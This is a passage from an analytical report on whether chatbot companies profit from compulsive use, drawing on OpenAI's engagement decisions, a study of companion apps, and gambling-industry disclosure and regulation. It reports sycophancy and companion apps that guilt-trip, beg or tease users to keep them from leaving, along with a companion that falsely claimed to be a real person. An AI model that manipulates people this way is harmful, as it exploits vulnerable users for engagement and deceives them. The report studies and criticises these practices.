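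It is also unclear who came back more often during the A/B test. Suppose half of all users normally return on a given day, and a new version raises the rate among the most vulnerable 2% to 90% without affecting anyone else. The overall rate becomes:

0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 90% = 50.8%

The number of daily users has risen by 1.6%, which might please staff who looked only at the total. The rise could come from compulsive use or from everyone finding ChatGPT slightly more useful, and neither OpenAI's account nor the Times article identifies the cause. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records might show which explanation is right.

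#### "Code Orange"

OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

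In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, four employees told the Times. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable, since a programmer will return to a chatbot whose code works. The goal in the memo was also compatible with OpenAI's later promise not to optimise for time spent, since the goal was a number of people rather than hours. Even so, Turley presented the weak appeal of a safer chatbot as a commercial problem, and an obvious way to fix it was to make the chatbot warmer.

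OpenAI did make ChatGPT warmer for customers who wanted that, by letting them choose among personalities. By mid-October, Altman had announced that it could be friendlier again, saying the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. Offering a choice is different from giving everyone a flattering chatbot, but the people most likely to use a chatbot compulsively may also be among the most likely to pick the friendliest setting.

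In a second memo in December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reported. Competition had therefore postponed one of the company's incentives to encourage heavier use. But the Journal extracts indicate that the memo also referred to user signals of the kind that had shaped GPT-4o.

#### The retirement of GPT-4o

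In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that the complaints in August had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement despite renewed protests from users, who objected partly because they found the newer model's personality cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

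The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. If OpenAI calculated it from the 800 million weekly users reported in late 2025, the group would be 800,000 people, or fewer if the company counted only daily users. The share among people who could choose GPT-4o must also have been higher than 0.1%, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers.

OpenAI's decision to remove GPT-4o is some evidence against the idea that it will do anything to keep attached users. A casino would probably keep a game if it knew some paying customers were unusually attached to it. But OpenAI could afford to lose these users, because they were a small share of the total and paid flat subscriptions, so their heavier use of GPT-4o brought in no extra revenue.

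### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Researchers can look for replies in deployed companion apps that seem to serve only to prolong a conversation. People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, especially after a long exchange, which gives the app a last chance to keep them talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes.

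The researchers had a language model hold a short conversation with each app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of them judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for example by guilt-tripping the user or ignoring the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

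The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and about 31% if Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is included. These rates come from conversations with only four exchanges before the goodbye, and may differ for someone who has talked to the same character for months.

#### Do the replies work?

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave each person a random reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges (with a slightly different neutral reply) and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

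| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
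| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the pushier replies made some people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were replying to be polite.

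Replies in which the chatbot grabbed the user or begged them to stay kept people in the conversation for less than an extra minute and made them much more inclined to quit the app. Promising one more thing kept people the longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not need an established relationship.

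An app with a flat subscription would lose money by begging users to stay, because it would pay for the extra messages and probably lose subscribers sooner. An app that sells credits or advertising could gain from a cliffhanger if each extra message brought in more than it cost. The two apps with the highest rates of manipulative replies did both carry advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five, and five apps are far too few to establish a pattern.

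The experiments involved paid volunteers and a single conversation. An extra minute and a half with a chatbot is not compulsive use, and nobody measured whether people came back the next day. It is also easier to say you would quit an imaginary app than to leave a real companion app.

#### Are these replies deliberate?

De Freitas and colleagues think the replies are part of the apps' default behaviour, because they appeared after such short conversations, and note that Flourish didn't produce them. But they didn't examine the apps' instructions or training, and there are other explanations. Characters in romantic fiction often beg people not to leave, so a language model playing one might do the same without being instructed to. Users, not the company, write many of the characters on Character.AI. Training a model on engagement could also have produced these replies, as described earlier.

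Character.AI warns people deleting their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared". This warning appears in the app's own menus rather than in a character's dialogue, so someone presumably wrote or approved it.

Such replies are fairly easy to detect, whatever their origin. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a test in which a language model checks a chatbot's replies for cliffhangers, attempts to make users feel guilty for being away, and other ways of prolonging a conversation. If a company runs such a test and leaves the replies in place, it can no longer call them an accident. OpenAI was in a similar position by October 2025, when it had already withdrawn one update for sycophancy and knew that some users were in serious trouble.

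### How far premise 4 holds

Companies can increase how much people use chatbots. The best evidence from a deployed product is OpenAI's A/B test, in which one version brought users back more often, although the size of the effect is not public. Smaller randomised experiments also found increases. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people given an expressive voice used ChatGPT almost two minutes a day longer than those given text, and a cliffhanger added a minute and a half to one conversation.

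Premise 4 requires more than this, because it concerns use by people who are vulnerable or already compulsive. Researchers have seen training lead a chatbot to single out such people, but only in simulations. In deployed products, they have found some of the conditions this would require, including users who approve of potentially harmful replies and companies that train on user approval. No published experiment has followed real users long enough to show a design choice turning ordinary use into compulsive use, so this part of the premise is plausible but unproven.

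## What could companies publish to show whether they profit from harm?

In February 2021 Kindred Group, a Stockholm-listed gambling company that ran the betting sites Unibet and 32Red, began publishing the share of its revenue that came from harmful gambling. A chatbot company could publish a similar figure for compulsive use. But Kindred's figure depended heavily on how it decided which customers to count, and a chatbot company's would too.

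### Kindred's figure

According to The Fintech Times, Kindred counted three groups of customers: those whose accounts it had closed because of addiction, those who had excluded themselves for six months or more, and those its software flagged as high risk. Kindred told the UK Parliament that the software used information such as session times, choice of products, deposit patterns, age and location. The software put each customer into one of four categories, from no risk to high risk, and only the high-risk category counted towards the published figure.

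Kindred Group's *Harmful gambling and solutions* gave the first figure, 4.3%, for the fourth quarter of 2020. The fourth-quarter figure fell in each of the next four years.

| Fourth quarter of | Share of revenue from high-risk customers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.3% |
| 2021 | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 2.7% |

Kindred had aimed to reach 0% in 2023. It missed the target, and in October of that year SBC News' *Kindred* (2023) reported that the share had crept up again. The French lottery company FDJ, now called FDJ United, took over Kindred in October 2024. Its web page *Our OBG's journey towards zero* describes zero as a "long-term commitment" and lists quarterly disclosure among its ongoing work.

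Kindred Group's *Kindred's Journey Towards Zero shows encouraging decline in high-risk revenue* (2025) attributes the fall to 2.7% to stricter measures, better internal processes and the company's exit from markets where it had no local licence. When a company leaves a country, any harmful gambling there disappears from its figures, but the gamblers may move to another site.

In the same announcement, Kindred says that 92.2% of the customers it detected improved their behaviour after it intervened. This doesn't show that the interventions worked. Software tends to flag people when their gambling is unusually heavy, so some would have cut back anyway, and Kindred gives no comparison with similar customers it left alone.

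### Why a company's figure can be so low

In the broad surveys described earlier, problem gamblers account for between a fifth and two-fifths of gambling revenue, many times Kindred's figure. Some of the gap exists because many surveys include people at moderate risk in this group, while Kindred left out its medium-risk customers.

Companies also fail to identify many problem gamblers. In a PwC (2017) survey, 80% of self-described problem gamblers had never used a self-exclusion tool. Software can identify some of them, but a person who loses £300 at each of ten sites may look like a moderate gambler on all of them.

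The period over which a company counts revenue also matters. A gambler who self-excludes in the first week of a quarter can lose little more with the company before the quarter ends, so counting only that quarter's revenue leaves out the earlier losses that led to the ban.

Kindred said that about 98% of its players gambled responsibly. If the other 2% were the customers who supplied 4.3% of its revenue, they spent about 2.2 times as much each as everyone else:

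(4.3 / 2) / (95.7 / 98) = 2.2

The same calculation for the surveys in France, Québec and Germany gives 10 to 16 times. Kindred may have stopped its problem gamblers before they lost much, or its software may have missed those who lost the most. The survey estimates could also be too high.

Kindred has argued that its heavier spenders are less of a concern. In its data, revenue from higher-spending accounts carried less risk than revenue from lower-spending ones, according to City A.M.'s *Kindred Group lowers revenue from high-risk players ahead of government white paper*. The British follow-up survey found the opposite. Kindred's result relied on its own risk categories, so it could reflect either real differences among its customers or errors in how the software classified them.

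A customer whom the software hasn't flagged is not necessarily safe, so Kindred's figure doesn't show that 96% of its revenue came from people gambling "safely and sustainably", although The Fintech Times reported it that way.

### How a detector changes the answer

Suppose a chatbot company has 1,000 users, and the 1% at risk of compulsive use spend ten times as much as the others.

| Users | Number | Spending each | Total |
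|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Everyone else | 990 | $10 | $9,900 |

At-risk users supply $1,000 of the $10,900, or 9.2%. Now suppose that the company's detector finds half of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The company will report:

(5 × $100 + 9.9 × $10) / $10,900 = 5.5%

The detector flags about 15 people, two-thirds of them by mistake. It therefore overstates the number of at-risk users and understates the revenue that comes from them.

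The company could then make the detector stricter, so that it finds only 30% of at-risk users and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. The reported share would fall to 2.9% even if nobody's behaviour changed, and the company could announce that it had almost halved its revenue from at-risk users.

An outside auditor could correct the figure by measuring the detector's mistakes. If *R* is the reported share and *T* is the true one:

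R = 0.5T + 0.01(1 − T)

T = (R − 0.01) / (0.5 − 0.01)

Setting *R* to 5.5% gives 9.2% again. The correction assumes that the detector finds at-risk users equally well however much they spend. If it misses the heaviest spenders, the true share will be higher.

To measure the mistakes, the auditor needs another way to tell who is at risk, such as a questionnaire. In an interview published by FDJ United, gambling researchers describe a similar check, in which they compared one operator's records on 21,464 customers with the customers' own answers to the PGSI, a questionnaire on problem gambling.

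Even an honest company needs its figures checked. Kindred Group's *Kindred reports on revenue from harmful gambling in the second quarter 2023* (2023) corrected the share for the two previous quarters from 3.3% to 3.5% and from 3.0% to 3.3%, after an error in handling data on self-excluded customers. The new figure of 3.1% was the third fall in a row, but it would have been a rise from the uncorrected 3.0%.

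Kindred deserves some credit for announcing the error. But it said that it kept changing how it monitored harmful gambling and did not intend to revise its old figures. Some of the decline from 4.3% to 2.7% could therefore come from changes in the measure. A chatbot company should keep its definition fixed or, if it finds a better one, publish results under both for at least a year.

### Six measures for chatbots

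A single figure would be easy to manipulate, so several measures would be better. The thresholds below for late-night and long sessions are only examples. Researchers would need to test which thresholds best match users' own reports of losing control.

| Measure | Data needed | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top shares:** the percentage of a year's use, revenue and profit from the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of individual users, ranked separately for each | Use, payments, advertising revenue and inference cost for each account | Leave out free users, or report a month instead of a year |
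| **Revenue from compulsive use:** the percentage of a year's revenue from people with signs of compulsive use, such as failed attempts to cut back | Revenue per user, matched with a questionnaire or with a detector tested against one | Make the detector stricter, or leave out closed accounts |
| **Late-night and very long sessions:** the percentage of users active between midnight and 5 a.m. on at least ten nights a month, and the percentage who chat for over three hours without a half-hour break | Times of messages and users' time zones | Count a new session whenever a user switches characters |
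| **Use beyond the user's own limit:** the hours and revenue that come after people reach limits they set themselves | Users' limits, logs of use and revenue | Hide the setting so that few people use it |
| **Regret surveys:** the percentage of time that people say, a day later, they would rather not have spent on the chatbot | Answers from a random sample, matched with hours of use | Ask straight after a pleasant conversation, or leave out people who have quit |
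| **Wellbeing in product tests:** changes in sleep, loneliness and control over use, for the average user and for the heaviest 1% | Random assignment to versions, with surveys before and after | Run tests too small to detect harm, or publish only the good results |

The shares of hours and profit that come from the heaviest users can show whether a company has much to gain from heavy use, though not who is harmed. If the heaviest 1% of users supplied 15% of the hours but only 1% of the profit, the company would have little direct financial reason to keep them talking. It would have more reason if they also supplied 15% of the profit.

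Late-night and long sessions are a weaker sign of compulsive use, because nurses work night shifts and programmers work long hours. A company would also have to exclude time when a chatbot works on a task while its user sleeps. These measures are more useful for companion apps, where a session usually means a person is awake and talking.

Companies could report how much use exceeds the limits people set for themselves, because those people have already said how much they want to use the chatbot. This covers only people who set limits, so companies should also publish how many do. In the digital-addiction experiment, 89% of people given a tool for setting limits chose ones that restricted their use. If only 1% of a chatbot's users set a limit, the setting is probably too hard to find.

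Companies that survey users about regret need to count the hours regretted as well as the people who regret them. Suppose that 1% of users account for 20% of the time spent on an app and regret all of it, while nobody else regrets any. Only 1% of users would report regret, but 20% of the time spent on the app would be regretted.

Product tests need a very large sample to show what happens to the heaviest users. A test on 1,000 people includes only about ten from the heaviest 1%. To survey 1,000 of the heaviest users for each version, a company would need to give each version to at least 100,000 people or recruit additional heavy users. It should also identify the heaviest 1% from their use before the test, because the new version may change who uses the chatbot most.

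Averages alone could be reassuring when they shouldn't be. If a new version improved the wellbeing of 99% of users by 0.01 standard deviations and reduced it by 0.3 among the heaviest 1%, the average would still rise:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.007 standard deviations

Of the six measures, revenue from compulsive use comes closest to showing whether companies profit from harm. Companies could publish the share of revenue that comes from their top users much sooner, because they already have most of the data.

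### What the FTC has asked for

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide some of this information. The FTC can compel companies to provide information for studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asks for each companion product's monthly revenue and profit, with revenue divided by source and by users' age group. It defines companion products broadly enough to include a general chatbot that offers advice or emotional support. Companies must also hand over:

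- any link they have made between revenue and measures of engagement
- their plans for making conversations longer or more frequent
- research on the product's effects, including A/B tests
- figures on when minors use it and for how long

The order's definition of a negative impact includes harm from "extended or excessive use", so the research it requests could cover compulsive use.

The order has some gaps. It requires only the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles for time spent, so two companies could give identical answers even if the heaviest 1% of users averaged three hours a day at one and twelve at the other. The order also lets each company define a chat session for itself.

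The order requires companies to report revenue by age, but not by amount of use. They must also hand over the results of any research they have done on how revenue varies with engagement, but a company that has done none may have nothing to submit.

The standard age groups put everyone aged 25 or over together, so the FTC's figures would not separate older people from 30-year-olds. But Scott and Gillibrand (2026), two US senators, urged the FTC to examine how companion products affect older people at risk. They cited Mr. Wongbandue, who had suffered a stroke and whose AI companion repeatedly assured him it was a real person.

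FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that companies were cooperating, that data was arriving, and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had chosen a small number of firms to make this one quicker. The report may reveal little about any one company, because the FTC will combine or anonymise confidential business information.

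### Other routes to disclosure

A Minnesota law goes further on heavy use than the FTC's order, but it covers social media platforms. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires them to publish how much time users spend on the platform, reported at eight points in the distribution, up to the 99.9th percentile. They must also publish how many notifications users get during each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

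These percentiles would tell outsiders something about top shares. If users of a chatbot averaged 10 minutes a day and the 99th percentile was 200 minutes, everyone in the top 1% would use it for at least 200 minutes. That group would therefore account for at least:

1% × 200 / 10 = 20% of all time spent

The law also requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The results they must publish cover the kinds of content people saw, such as posts users considered low quality, but not users' wellbeing. A similar rule for chatbots would need to add measures of sleep, loneliness and loss of control.

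Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers, but not the public, can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The research must concern risks to society, including serious harm to mental wellbeing. A researcher could in principle ask for logs matched with survey answers. But many companion apps are too small to be covered, and a service where people talk only to a chatbot may not count as either a platform or a search engine.

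US accounting rules require publicly traded companies to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of revenue. No chatbot subscriber will come close to that, and the rule doesn't cover groups, such as a vulnerable 1% of subscribers who together supply 10%. Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about major risks to their business, so a chatbot company might have to warn them if a new law on compulsive use could remove a large part of its revenue.

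Gambling companies may tell investors about such revenue even when no rule requires it. When FDJ (2024) announced that its bid for Kindred had succeeded, it told investors that the two companies were the only gambling operators with clear objectives for reducing revenue from high-risk players. This was good publicity for both firms, but it also suggests that few competitors had followed Kindred in more than three years. If only one company publishes such a figure, it may look worse than rivals that publish nothing, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

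### Privacy and the risk of labelling users

To detect compulsive use from conversations, a company would have to make inferences about people's mental health from some of their most private writing. OpenAI already does this to estimate how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional attachment. Linking those signs to payments would go further, because the company would need to know how much each flagged person spent.

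Such a label could do harm even if it were accurate. The company could use it to target sales at people who can't stop talking to the chatbot, much as casinos have used VIP schemes to keep their heaviest gamblers. The label could also leak or pass to a new owner. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a commentator's account of bankruptcy proceedings, reports that a bidder offered $10 million for a package containing Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, and that users would not be asked for consent again under the deal.

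Companies can measure compulsive use by surveying a random sample of users, without labelling every user. With respondents' consent, an outside researcher could match their answers to their payments and hours of use, without anyone having to read their conversations. The researcher would publish only totals and then delete the matched records.

However, if 1% of users were at risk, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about 50 of them, so a few heavy spenders could change the result, as in the gambling surveys. Inviting extra heavy users and then weighting the answers to correct for this would help.

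A company may have good reason to run a detector, because the detector might prompt the chatbot to suggest a break or a source of support to a particular person in trouble, which an anonymous survey can't do. If the company does run one, it should keep the results away from marketing and pricing staff.

### Trade secrets

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to block Minnesota's law, arguing that it violates free speech and would force companies to reveal trade secrets, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). Paul Taske, NetChoice's associate director of litigation, said that publishing the algorithms that choose what users see could help bad actors and make American companies less competitive.

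This argument is much weaker against most of the six measures. A rival would learn little about how to build a chatbot from knowing that 4% of another company's revenue came from compulsive users. Kindred reported its figure for about four years while competing with firms that kept theirs private.

Profit by user is more sensitive, since it could reveal what a company pays for inference. Publishing product tests could reveal features before their release. Companies could send both to a regulator or auditor in full and publish a summary later.

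### How a target could backfire

A company can reduce its revenue from vulnerable users by closing their accounts. This may protect a gambler, though they can move to another site. Suddenly losing a companion chatbot could distress someone who relies on it, as the protests over GPT-4o's retirement suggest, and they might replace it with an app that has fewer safeguards. Auditors should therefore follow a sample of people who leave, and include the revenue they supplied before leaving.

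The percentage of revenue that comes from at-risk users can also fall because the rest of the business grows. If the invented company still earned $1,000 from at-risk users but doubled its total revenue by selling to businesses, the percentage would drop from 9.2% to 4.6%. MiniMax's revenue from business customers grew eightfold in a year, so the effect could be large. Readers could see this effect if companies published the percentage along with the amount at-risk users spend and the number of them.

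If companies only have to publish what they already know, they can easily report no revenue from compulsive users by not looking for them, and companies that study harm will look worse than those that don't. A disclosure rule would therefore have to require companies to survey their users and publish the results, and let someone other than the company choose the sample and the questions.

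## Have duties of care worked in gambling, games and social media?

A company could publish every measure described above and still profit from compulsive use. A duty of care goes further, because it obliges the company to look for customers in trouble and intervene. Gambling has the longest record of such duties. Firm deposit limits and phone calls to the biggest losers have both reduced customers' losses at the companies that used them. Less evidence shows that they reduced harm, and some heavy gamblers use unlicensed sites that ignore the rules. The evidence from limits on gaming time and lawsuits over social media is much weaker so far.

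### What the duty demands

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* sets out the duty for Britain's online operators in three steps:

- **Identify:** The company must monitor each account from the day it opens. It has to consider how much and how long the customer gambles, changes in spending, and anything the customer tells it.
- **Act:** The response must match the signs of harm, and can go as far as closing the account. If the signs are strong, the company must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonus offers.
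- **Evaluate:** The company must check whether its action changed the customer's behaviour.

An operator that breaks these rules risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence. But each operator decides which signs count as strong, much as Kindred decided which customers were high risk. As a partial safeguard, operators must check that they contact at least as many customers as published rates of problem gambling imply.

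Operators can satisfy that safeguard with automated messages. In the first three months of 2026, the largest online operators contacted customers 5.2 million times, 32% more than a year earlier, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). Most contacts were automated, and the number made directly by staff fell 9%.

### Deposit limits in the Netherlands

The Dutch duty is more specific. Since October 2024, operators have had to check that a customer can afford to deposit more than €700 in a month, or €300 if they are 24 or younger, before accepting the deposit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* (2024). Without that check, the regulator expects the operator to block further deposits until the next month. Operators must also show customers a pop-up every 30 minutes with the time they have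 spent playing.

*Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), by the regulator Kansspelautoriteit, compares the periods before and after the change. Before the change, 9.7% of players deposited more than these amounts. The share fell to 3.8% in the first month and 2.2% by March 2025. Average losses fell by 31%, from €116 a month to €80, according to SBC News (2025).

These figures probably exaggerate the fall, because a person can have accounts with several operators. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* reports that customers lost €602 million in the second half of 2025 through 1.38 million accounts a month, which the regulator estimated were used by only about 500,000 people. That is about €73 a month per account, or €200 per person. The €80 average is much closer to the figure per account. The number of accounts had risen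 by 90,000 in six months, which the regulator thought was probably because of the deposit limit. Some people may have been losing as much as before, spread over more sites.

Others may have moved to illegal sites. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch study finds rise in traffic to illegal gambling sites* reports that visits to such sites rose after the limits began, and that their estimated share of the money had reached 50%. Yet the regulator estimated that 93% of players gambled legally. Both estimates can be true if illegal sites attract the heaviest gamblers. If no one used both kinds of site, the 7% who gambled illegally would be spending, on average, about 13 times as much as the rest.

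Some people in the industry dispute the 93% estimate and think the illegal market is larger. Nobody has reliable records from illegal sites, so total Dutch gambling losses may have fallen by far less than 31%, or not at all.

### What Britain changed

#### VIP schemes

In October 2020, the Gambling Commission restricted VIP schemes, which had featured in seven in ten of its enforcement cases against online operators, according to the Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. Operators must now check where a VIP's money comes from and whether the person can afford to lose it. A named senior executive is personally accountable for each scheme.

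Membership had already fallen by 70% before the rules took effect, after the Gambling Commission told the industry in 2019 to improve its conduct. The estimated fall was 90% in 2021, according to SBC News (2025), and membership was still far below its old level in 2024.

This is one of the clearest changes in how companies behave, but it doesn't show that the former VIPs gambled less. The Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring* acknowledges that the regulator has no way to monitor whether scheme members are being harmed. The regulator asked operators about unintended consequences, and most knew of none, but they would be unlikely to know if a former VIP had gone to an illegal site.

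#### Stake limits for online slots

In April 2025, Britain limited online slot stakes to £5 a spin, and in May it lowered the limit to £2 for people aged 18 to 24. The *Market overview* covers the fourth quarter after the change.

| Online slots at the largest operators | January–March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | +7% |
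| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Revenue per session | £3.82 | −5% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | −12% |

Revenue per active account rose by about 6%, so customers as a whole did not lose less. The fall in long sessions may be less encouraging than it looks, because some operators changed how they measure session length during the year. Over the whole financial year, online casino revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*).

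The limits may still have reduced the largest losses. Someone who used to stake £50 a spin would need ten times as many spins to risk the same amount. If these people lost less while millions of others played slightly more, total revenue could rise even if the rule was working. The published averages don't show the two groups separately, and there is no similar group of British gamblers without the limit for comparison.

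An independent evaluation by the National Centre for Social Research might do better. The centre is combining operators' data with surveys and interviews, and planned to report by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*).

Earlier rules on the design of online slots had a similar result. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that play seemed to become less intense and that there was no sizeable shift to other gambling products, but slots revenue continued to rise.

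#### Financial checks

British operators already make light checks for signs of financial trouble on customers who spend £150 a month. The Gambling Commission tested a more detailed check on the highest spenders, using data from credit reference agencies. These customers were two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year, according to Helen Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*. Operators were not always identifying them.

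In July 2026, the Gambling Commission decided to introduce the detailed checks in stages. For most customers, they will at first apply only after net deposits of more than £5,000 in 24 hours, which fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed. The threshold will eventually fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, with lower thresholds for under-25s. The first stage had no start date when the decision was announced, so there are no results yet.

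The checks will also have little force in their early stages. The Gambling Commission has promised not to punish operators for failing to act on what a check finds, provided they meet their existing duties. It wants to avoid heavy-handed responses that might push customers to illegal sites. Helen Rhodes expects the checks to reduce the industry's revenue, mainly because high spenders in financial difficulty will spend less, which implies that operators earn money from people they are supposed to protect.

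#### Gamblers who use illegal sites

None of these British measures has been shown to drive people to illegal sites, but many vulnerable gamblers already use such sites. In *UKGC Study* (2026), an analysis of bank records found that 45% of people who repeatedly paid illegal sites were problem gamblers by their PGSI scores. Since 91% of these people also used licensed sites, a limit at one licensed site may only send them back to an illegal site they already know. But licensed operators can see part of their gambling and so still have a chance to help.

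### Norway's limits and phone calls

Norway has gone further than Britain. In October 2016, its state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, capped each customer's losses at 20,000 kroner a month (about $2,000) across all its games. For riskier games, customers also had to choose a personal limit before they could play.

A survey the following month asked customers what they did after reaching their personal limits. Of those the company's software rated high risk, 71% said they stopped until the limit reset, and 16% said they gambled with another company. Fewer than a tenth of the invited customers replied, and people may not admit to gambling elsewhere. Still, the answers suggest a limit at one company can stop many heavy gamblers for the rest of the month.

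Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in which Norsk Tipping contacted its biggest losers. *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* describes 1,003 groups of three customers, all from the top 0.5% by spending and matched by age, sex and losses. In each group, one person got a phone call about their gambling, one got a letter and one was not contacted. To keep lucky wins from distorting the results, the researchers then tracked theoretical losses, which are the amount staked multiplied by the house's average advantage.

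| Contact | Change in theoretical losses over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Phone call | −30% |
| Letter | −13% |
| None | −7% |

Gamblers who got a call cut their losses by about a quarter compared with those who were not contacted. The latter group also cut back slightly. Kindred's figures on its own interventions had no comparison group, so they don't measure how much its customers would have cut back anyway.

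*Reaching Out to Big Losers* seems to report year-long results for only 596 of the groups, those in which the trial went as planned. People who answer such a call may be more ready to change than people who don't, so calling every heavy gambler could have a smaller effect. The company's records also can't show whether anyone moved to a foreign site.

These customers lost an average of 88,197 kroner in 2016, or about 7,350 a month, well under the overall limit. A cap that most customers would tolerate may therefore miss many people in trouble, which is a reason to also contact customers individually.

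National surveys suggest that harm fell too. The number of problem gamblers in Norway dropped from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in the next survey, and fewer people used offshore sites, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says*. During that time, Norsk Tipping lowered its loss limits, and the government restricted payments to foreign operators and banned their advertising. The surveys can't separate the effects of these measures, but a loss limit is more likely to reduce total gambling if the alternatives are hard to find and pay for.

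Evidence from Finland offers some support for duties of care in gambling. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* found that after Finland restricted slot machines and required players to set limits, online gambling did not fully offset the drop in spending on the machines. However, the study had no data on offshore sites.

### Time limits and loot boxes in games

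In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Companies had to identify minors and enforce the limits.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) analysed 7 billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before and after China's playtime limits began. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of gamer profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Several countries without such limits saw similar or larger rises, so the limits probably did not cause the increase. The researchers also found no fall in heavy play after China tightened the limits in 2021.

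The data did not include players' ages, so they could not show whether children played less. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If 6.4% of the heavy players in the study were minors, and every one of them stopped, the rate of heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%. Ordinary changes in how much adults play could easily hide a drop that small.

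There were also about 2.4 billion profiles, far more than China's population, which means many people must have had several. Someone who played three games for two hours each might not have counted as a heavy player.

The data came from games made with Unity, a development tool popular with small studios. Tencent says it complied with the rule, but thousands of small companies may not have checked ages. Children could have moved to those companies' games or borrowed an adult's account. Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. That may be right for small studios' games, but the study is weak evidence about Chinese children's gaming as a whole.

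From 2011 to 2021, South Korea banned under-16s from playing online games after midnight. The ban did not seem to reduce playing time either, though that evidence is self-reported by players.

Belgian law required companies to remove gambling-like loot boxes from their games, but Zendle and colleagues cite research that found widespread non-compliance. If the boxes remain on sale, researchers can't use the ban to test whether removing them would reduce harm.

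### Lawsuits and fines over addictive social media

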